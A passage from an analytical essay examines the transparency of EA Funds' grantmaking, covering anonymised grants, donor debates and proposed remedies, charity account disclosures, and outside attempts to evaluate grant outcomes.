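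The $233,000 grant for work with British civil servants is nearly 15 times as large but has only a one-sentence description. Donors cannot tell how many people the organisation advised, how long the money was meant to last, why the managers thought the work would succeed, or why the organisation wanted anonymity. Under the 2021 policy, an established organisation that wanted privacy might have a slightly lower chance of funding, but it is unclear whether the managers considered this one established.

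There could be a good reason for the secrecy. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* mentions grantees who work on contentious political issues, whose opponents could use the information against them. British civil servants have to be politically impartial, so a group that works with them might worry about hostile attention. But Zhang and colleagues could have given a reason like this without naming the group, as Daniel did for the $10,000 grant in 2021. It is hard to defend explaining the doctor's grant at greater length than the group's, because the doctor had the most obvious claim to privacy and the group's grant involved much more of donors' money.

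### The argument over the policy

In defence of the policy, Bergal said several people had told EA Funds they were not applying because they did not want a public report. Some might worry about future jobs. Bergal wanted at least LTFF to become a good default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and thought the benefits of funding more people outweighed the loss of transparency.

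The evidence for this was thin, since nobody can count the people who never apply. The later figures support it a little. Eight recipients wanted anonymity in a period with 41 grants, so a fair number of people value it. But asking was easy, and many of them might have applied without the option.

Devon Fritz, the first to object, was sceptical that paying for individuals' mental health support was among the best ways to improve the long-term future. If LTFF made such grants privately, Fritz would not know to give elsewhere, and a donor who wanted to support them would not know that LTFF made them. This is a good objection because donors need this information to choose between funds, even if they trust the managers to be honest.

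In April 2022, Parikh told another worried donor that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders, so that donors would not be funding projects they could learn little or nothing about. This was not entirely accurate, because the fund itself had paid for the two unreported grants in late 2021. Donors learned this from a payout report three months after Parikh's comment. The fund paid for another unreported grant in 2023 or 2024. The amounts were small, but donors were entitled to a correct description of the practice.

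Parikh also wrote that EA Funds was mostly for donors who were happy to rely on the managers' judgment. That August, a commenter, RobertJones, pointed out that this conflicted with advice from Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income and handles donations for EA Funds. Its website recommended that "most people" give through a reputable fund, and the first four it listed were EA Funds, but most people are in no position to assess individual fund managers. Zhang agreed that there seemed to be a "communication mismatch", though he thought the animal welfare and global health funds were easier to understand than LTFF.

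This problem no longer applies to EAIF, for an unrelated reason. Giving What We Can now recommends only funds whose managers it has investigated, and it says on its EAIF page that it has not yet looked into the fund's grantmaking. It still accepts donations to the fund.

Other exchanges were much harsher, and the collapse of FTX in November 2022 gave critics a further argument. Under the EA Funds post, one critic asked why anyone would donate to a "mystery fund". Zhang replied that people who were uncomfortable trusting the managers' judgment probably shouldn't donate, and suggested they give to projects or established organisations they knew. The critic answered that trust was fine if donors could verify the decisions, but that "for all we know" the managers could be giving money to charities run by their friends. The reply was that the vast majority of recipients did not opt out of public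 reports, and that the charity's trustees had oversight of large grants. The figures above support this reply on unreported grants, but it does little to address concerns about anonymised grants, which have involved far more money.

One grantmaker also argued that publishing names would not prove that the money was safe, and that charities normally rely on accountants, auditors and the law for this. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of theft, since an auditor can check that a payment went to the person in the records. But an auditor would not usually ask whether that person was a manager's friend or whether someone else deserved the money more. To guard against favouritism, the fund makes managers stand aside from some decisions and discloses their ties in the write-ups. Disclosing a tie could reveal the recipient of an anonymised grant, so donors lose much of that protection on the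 grants where they most need it.

### Proposed remedies

Fritz suggested publishing totals by type of grant, for example that $100,000 went to individuals' mental health in one quarter. Bergal liked the idea and guessed that most recipients would agree, but wanted them to be able to refuse even this. The March 2024 report gives more detail on anonymised grants than Fritz proposed, listing each one with an amount and a purpose. For the unreported grant it gives only the amount. A total by type would not help much here, because there was only one such grant in nine months. The total would describe that grant, and its recipient had asked for no public report.

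Another commenter wanted donors to be able to restrict their money to publicly reported grants. EA Funds replied that this would probably change nothing, because other donors' money would cover the private grants. For example, if a fund spends $99 on public grants and $1 on unreported ones, donors could restrict $60 to public grants and the managers could still pay for the unreported ones from the other $40. The restriction would only affect which grants are made if it covered more than $99.

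The fund's figures support this reply. From June 2023 to March 2024, restricted donations would have prevented the $2,500 unreported grant only if they had exceeded 99.8% of the money. If the restriction had also ruled out anonymised grants, it would have started to limit grants at about 62%. Individual donors gave about $1.2 million of the $3.2 million the fund received in the nine months before that report, and Open Philanthropy's matching money made up the rest, so the managers could have made the same grants even if every individual donor had chosen the restricted option.

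The commenter's side replied that more money for the fund leads on average to more private grants, just as buying more meat leads on average to more animal deaths. That is true, but restricted donations have the same effect because they free up other money. The argument therefore supports giving elsewhere more than it supports adding the option to restrict donations. EA Funds was willing to ask Giving What We Can for the feature if more people wanted it, which might at least have shown how many donors cared.

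In a separate forum discussion, a commenter proposed a jury of randomly selected donors who would sign confidentiality agreements, read what EA Funds would otherwise have published, and vote on whether a grant was reasonable and whether the secrecy was justified. EA Funds would commit in advance to publishing the votes. Recipients could remove a few names from the list of possible jurors to keep the information from people they knew. Another commenter objected that if jurors did not learn the recipient's name, the fund could still give money to someone with a known history of bad behaviour. This commenter also wanted jurors to look at small grants to individuals, whereas the original proposal was for larger grants. The proposer was open to giving jurors a random sample of small grants.

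A jury would be a lot of work for unreported grants, since there were only three in the two periods with figures, worth $14,167 in total. It would make more sense for a large anonymised grant, such as the $233,000 for work with civil servants. Jurors could have read the managers' reasons for that grant, and other donors could have learned something useful from the jurors' votes without anyone being identified. The same commenter also suggested that above a certain amount the managers should state explicitly that the case for a grant was strong enough to justify the loss of transparency, which they could do in a sentence.

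### What charity accounts disclose

Some information about grants must be published whatever the recipients prefer. Until the merger with CEA, EA Funds was a project of two charities called Effective Ventures, one in Britain and one in the United States, and both have to file public accounts. One commenter in the 2021 thread wrote that the British charity's annual report named every recipient except individuals and those that received less than £25,000. If so, EA Funds could not promise anonymity to an organisation that wanted £25,000 or more, though the commenter believed there was an exception for cases of serious prejudice. Another commenter doubted this because they had looked in the accounts for a significant LTFF grant to a Cambridge University department and had not found it.

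If the first commenter is right, the organisation that received $233,000 should appear in the accounts, provided that the British charity paid the grant and did not use the exception. Finding it would still take some guesswork. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) puts the money for all four EA Funds in a single restricted fund called "EA Funds Grantmaking", which spent about £4.6 million that year, and gives no separate total for EAIF. The charity made £11.8 million in grants overall, including through other projects.

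The accounts are more useful for conflicts of interest involving the charity's trustees and senior staff. They disclose that Effective Altruism Germany received £469,513 in support while Patrick Gruban, one of its co-directors, was a trustee of Effective Ventures, and that Gruban had no part in the decisions. These disclosures would not normally include a grant to a friend of a fund manager.

The American charity has to name organisations that receive more than $5,000, but does not have to name individuals. Grantable's summary of the charity's 2025 filing lists 48 grants totalling $9.14 million, the smallest being $5,212. Rethink Priorities received $503,000 for "General nonprofit support", but the entry doesn't show which fund paid or what the money was for. Both countries' rules therefore reveal least about grants to individuals, the people for whom EA Funds made privacy easiest.

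A full picture also requires both charities' accounts. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' and Strategic Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) covers both charities, but they separated in December 2022, and Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) covers only the British one. The accounts can be slow to appear. The Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns* page shows that the British charity filed its annual return for the year to June 2022 on 6 October 2023, 159 days late. It filed its accounts for the year to June 2024 on time, on 30 April 2025, but the payout report covering most of the same months had been public for eleven months by then.

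## What have outsiders been able to check?

A payout report can explain a grant as soon as the managers make it, but the grant's results only become clear later. When Shlegeris gave his reasons for funding Rational Animations in May 2021, readers could assess his argument immediately but had to wait for the videos to judge the result. Even if the videos were good, someone would still have to find out whether viewers did anything differently and whether the channel would have made the same videos without the grant.

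Outsiders have had the most success checking how much money was granted. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined EA Funds' grants database with those of three other grantmakers to estimate how much the movement's funders gave each year. It reported a steady decline since 2022, but withdrew some of its observations after a data update. The entries in EA Funds' database describe only what recipients planned to do, so checking results requires other sources.

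### A missing video game

Nicolae (2024) noticed that EA Funds published payout reports but very little about outcomes. For *Review of Past Grants*, posted on the forum in June 2024, Nicolae picked projects from the database and searched for what they had produced.

The post describes a $100,000 grant that a company called Lone Pine Games received in July 2022. The grant was to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no mention of the game online except in EA Funds' listing. The company had released only one game, a city simulator from 2020, and had since abandoned it.

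This grant came from LTFF. Nicolae wrote that the surprises were mainly in LTFF and EAIF, but gave no example from EAIF. The closest thing to one in the comments was a complaint that $50,000 grants to organisers of university groups showed poor judgment and had damaged the movement's reputation. The commenter did not look at what the organisers had achieved.

Nicolae chose Lone Pine Games because it was a company, not an individual. The post also mentions "numerous other cases, many even worse", including creators who had made almost nothing and researchers who had published no papers, but it doesn't list or count them, so readers couldn't tell whether such failures were common. One commenter asked for a fair sample, not cherry-picked in either direction. The commenter thought it was reasonable to gamble on a game's popularity, but said that whether the game existed at all "shouldn't be a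 big roll of the dice".

The LTFF manager who had evaluated the application replied that the grant was bad in retrospect and that most early projects of this kind fail. Money had also been unusually plentiful in 2022. This is a fair defence of a single grant if the fund also has some big successes, since a fund that bets on a few of those should expect many failures. But nobody had published a count of the successes either. Another commenter suggested labelling the risky grants in advance, so that nobody could choose flattering or damaging examples afterwards.

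In the most useful reply, someone at EA Funds explained that recipients submit progress reports every six months, which staff use when deciding whether to fund them again. They believed that the game's developer had worked the promised hours, and offered to compare Nicolae's other cases with the internal reports. So EA Funds had some information about outcomes, but outsiders could only see whether a finished product had appeared online.

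Nicolae's method would work even less well for EAIF. In the 2024 figures that Besceli published, about $405,000, or 28% of the money, went to content and research, which usually produce work that outsiders can find online. Most of the rest went to groups, services and infrastructure. A web search would reveal little about whether, for example, a part-time organiser in Barcelona had done a good job.

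### Newspeak House

A reader in London made the clearest attempt to check an EAIF grant by asking about Newspeak House. Zhang and colleagues had listed a $31,888 grant for a year of support to the venue, awarded in August 2023. The reader knew it as a place that held occasional conference after-parties and meetups for blog readers.

The commenter who answered didn't mention any connection to the fund. At one to three events a month, Newspeak House would have hosted 12 to 36 events for EA UK, the national group, during the year of the grant. If the money paid for nothing else, each event cost about $890 to $2,660.

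That showed that the grant had a plausible purpose, but not that it had achieved anything. The events had run for years, so the venue might have hosted them without the money. The reader needed to know what had changed after August 2023.

Zhang and colleagues gave more detail about the Amsterdam office, one of their highlighted grants. The office had received 735 visits from 75 outside visitors and hosted 16 events. These figures measure use rather than impact, but a donor could at least compare them with next year's. Similar figures for Newspeak House might have made the question unnecessary.

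### Requests for evaluations

Another reader of the same report asked whether the fund would evaluate its past grants. The fund replied that this should "probably be in our next post", and that staff were spending a large fraction of their time on what had gone well and badly. The fund has not published a payout report since. Besceli's late-2025 fundraising post lists some previous grants but does not evaluate them.

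People had been asking for grant evaluations for years. In an earlier exchange, a manager said that the team had discussed some loose ideas for evaluating grants but had very little capacity. The manager would have been very surprised if the team had decided never to do it. In 2022, *Red Teaming CEA's Community Building Work* found that EA Funds, which had received about $50 million, "has never published any post-grant assessments". When its author repeated this under Nicolae's post, someone pointed to an outside evaluation of LTFF. That evaluation covered only about two dozen grants from one fund, so it didn't resolve the broader complaint.

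In the comments on *Review of Past Grants*, the same person who described the progress reports wrote that EA Funds had commissioned some retrospective work but was unhappy with the results. They added that better evaluations should be a priority for the second half of 2024, though this plan was mainly about LTFF. They didn't say who had done the earlier work or what was wrong with it.

One obstacle to outside evaluation is finding people to do it. A commenter on the 2022 critique pointed out that anyone good at evaluating grants could probably make grants instead, and that writing public evaluations is not much fun. Money is less of a problem. A commenter on Nicolae's post suggested spending 2% of a fund's grants on an outside evaluator, and thought $60,000 would pay for a review of about three years of grants. EAIF expected to grant $2.8 million in 2025, and 2% of that is $56,000.

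Another, cheaper proposal was to email recipients a form that showed their original goals and asked how well they had met them, with random audits to encourage honest answers. The 2022 critique expressed doubt that self-assessment would be reliable and favored even a very quick outside check of which projects had taken place at all. Such a check would have revealed that the video game was missing. EA Funds could do much of this checking with the progress reports it already collects.

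EAIF has used an outside evaluation at least once. Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, evaluated the EA Forum Wiki, a reference work hosted on the forum, and his findings informed the managers' decision to renew its funding. This was a good use of an evaluation because it could affect funding, but the evaluation covered only one project, which anyone could already read online.

The other partial exception is the list of five grants with "outstanding outcomes" on the fund's page, worth about $213,000 in total. EA Funds gives the purpose of each grant but not its outcome. For example, it says that the $93,000 for Effective Altruism Australia was for the group's first paid chief executive, but not what the group achieved under that person. Besceli described the same five grants in almost the same words and linked to the fund's page for more information, but the page doesn't add any.

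The entry for Rethink Wellbeing comes closest to describing a result. The organisation received $50,000 to run a mental health programme for about 175 people, with gains "worth ~30 FTEs/yr", or about 30 full-time workers for a year. That would be about a sixth of a working year per participant, and the fund would have paid less than $1,700 for each year of full-time work. If this is true, it may be one of the best grants the fund has made. But the wording reads like a forecast from an application, and the page does not show how the figure was calculated or whether anyone checked it afterwards.

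Elsewhere on the page, EA Funds mentions two finished products: a tool for dividing donations between causes and a book about scholarships. Donors can at least confirm that these exist. There has been no broader retrospective on EAIF's grants. The merger may make one more likely, since CEA says in *Building Sustainable Momentum* that it has hired a director for strategy, monitoring and evaluation.

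### Counting words

In February 2024, an LTFF donor argued on the forum that the movement's grantmakers, especially Open Philanthropy, should explain their grants at greater length. The donor looked up Open Philanthropy's largest grant in each of 30 areas and found that 23 of the 30 public explanations were one paragraph long, although the grants averaged $14.2 million.

For EA Funds, the donor put the grants database into a spreadsheet, counted the words describing each grant and divided by the grant amount. The average was 1.57 words per $1,000. Charity Entrepreneurship wrote about 11,700 words on each idea it recommended and gave each new charity about $143,000, which is 81.8 words per $1,000. The donor concluded that Charity Entrepreneurship shared 52 times as much information per dollar as EA Funds.

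The two figures are not comparable. The 1.57 appears to be an average of the ratios for individual grants, which gives small grants as much weight as large ones. For example, a $300 grant to EA Malaysia has a ten-word entry, or 33.3 words per $1,000, while a $66,000 grant to EA Sweden has a 17-word entry, or 0.26. For Charity Entrepreneurship, the donor instead divided average length by average funding. The same method gives 0.19 for EA Funds, whose entries averaged 14.4 words and whose grants averaged $76,000.

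The first 99 grants in the spreadsheet, all from 2023, include 31 from EAIF. Those 31 grants total $679,517 and are described in 451 words altogether.

| Words per $1,000 | Average of each grant's ratio | Average length divided by average amount |
|---|---|---|
| EA Funds, whole database | 1.57 | 0.19 |
| EAIF, 31 grants from 2023 | 3.41 | 0.66 |
| Charity Entrepreneurship, 2023 | Not calculated | 81.8 |

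EAIF scores higher than EA Funds as a whole on both measures, but only because its grants are smaller; its entries are about the same length, at 14.5 words. The EA Malaysia grant alone accounts for almost a third of the 3.41.

Zhang objected that the donor had ignored the longer reports on the forum. LTFF's latest had 13,000 words on 327 grants, or about 40 words each. The donor replied that only 15 of those grants had more than a sentence, and that 40 words per grant would be 0.53 words per $1,000, still less than 1.57. But this comparison mixes the two methods. The 0.53 should be compared with 0.19, so including the forum reports would make a large difference.

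The donor calculated that even if every grant had a write-up as long as the two Zhang had written for LTFF, at 529 words each, EA Funds would reach only 7 words per $1,000, still far below Charity Entrepreneurship. Zhang thought the comparison was unreasonable because Charity Entrepreneurship researches a handful of ideas in depth each year, while LTFF alone makes about 200 grants. He estimated that writing them all up would take 500 to 1,000 pages a year, and asked which of his other posts he should drop to make time.

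Length is a weak measure of transparency for other reasons too. Zhang pointed out that it's easy to write a lot without telling donors anything. A short entry can be enough if the reasoning is available elsewhere. The spreadsheet has a ten-word entry for a $2.5 million grant from the global health fund, but that fund has almost always followed GiveWell's recommendations, which GiveWell explains in detail. The EAIF entries describe what the money was for, so doubling their length would not necessarily show donors whether any of the projects had worked.

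The donor agreed that word counts were far from ideal and liked another commenter's better idea. EA Funds could choose about 10% of its grants at random, after making its decisions, and explain those properly. The donor thought this would be more than half as valuable as explaining every grant. It would also give readers a fair picture of the average grant, which they can't get from highlights picked by the managers. The idea was practical, since EA Funds had already selected grants at random for posts about what EAIF and LTFF might fund with more money.

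### The Meta Funding Landscape Report

Tan (2024), in *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, was more critical of EAIF. Tan worked at the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, which studies how to prioritize causes. Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors, commissioned the report. Tan collected data on grants, surveyed the community and interviewed staff and donors from the main funders. Tan found broad agreement that EAIF "has not been operating smoothly", and thought hiring more people to process grants would help.

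Tan also criticised EA Funds for "not posting reports or having public metrics of success". Zhang replied that EA Funds did publish payout reports, and wrote more about its grants and decisions than any other funder in the movement he knew of. He accepted that the lack of clear metrics and cost-effectiveness analyses was a reasonable complaint. Tan then explained that the criticism was about reports of success, since a payout is a cost, not a result. This complaint was right, but Tan's original wording was wrong, and a third commenter suggested rewriting the sentence to make the point clear.

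Some of the evidence was weak. The views that Tan attributed to "EA Funds leadership" came from notes on one informal call with its project lead, who disagreed with Tan's account of almost all of them. Tan stood by the notes. A CEA employee who managed grants for local groups made a similar complaint, saying they had expected a chat and didn't know that Tan would publish some of it or present it as CEA's view. Another interviewee thought Tan's account was "broadly correct" but asked for a few changes. Tan kept the interviewees anonymous and redacted parts of the public version, so readers could not judge how much weight to give the critics.

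Readers could check one of the disputes against published figures. Tan had written that applicants waited an unreasonable time for a decision, and Zhang answered that other funders were just as slow. Tan replied that the right comparison was with EAIF's own aim of answering most applications within three weeks and all within two months. A month after Tan's report came out, Zhang and colleagues reported a median response time of 27 days and an average of 42. At least half of the applicants had waited longer than three weeks, so the fund had missed its first target. The median and average do not show whether it answered every application within two months.
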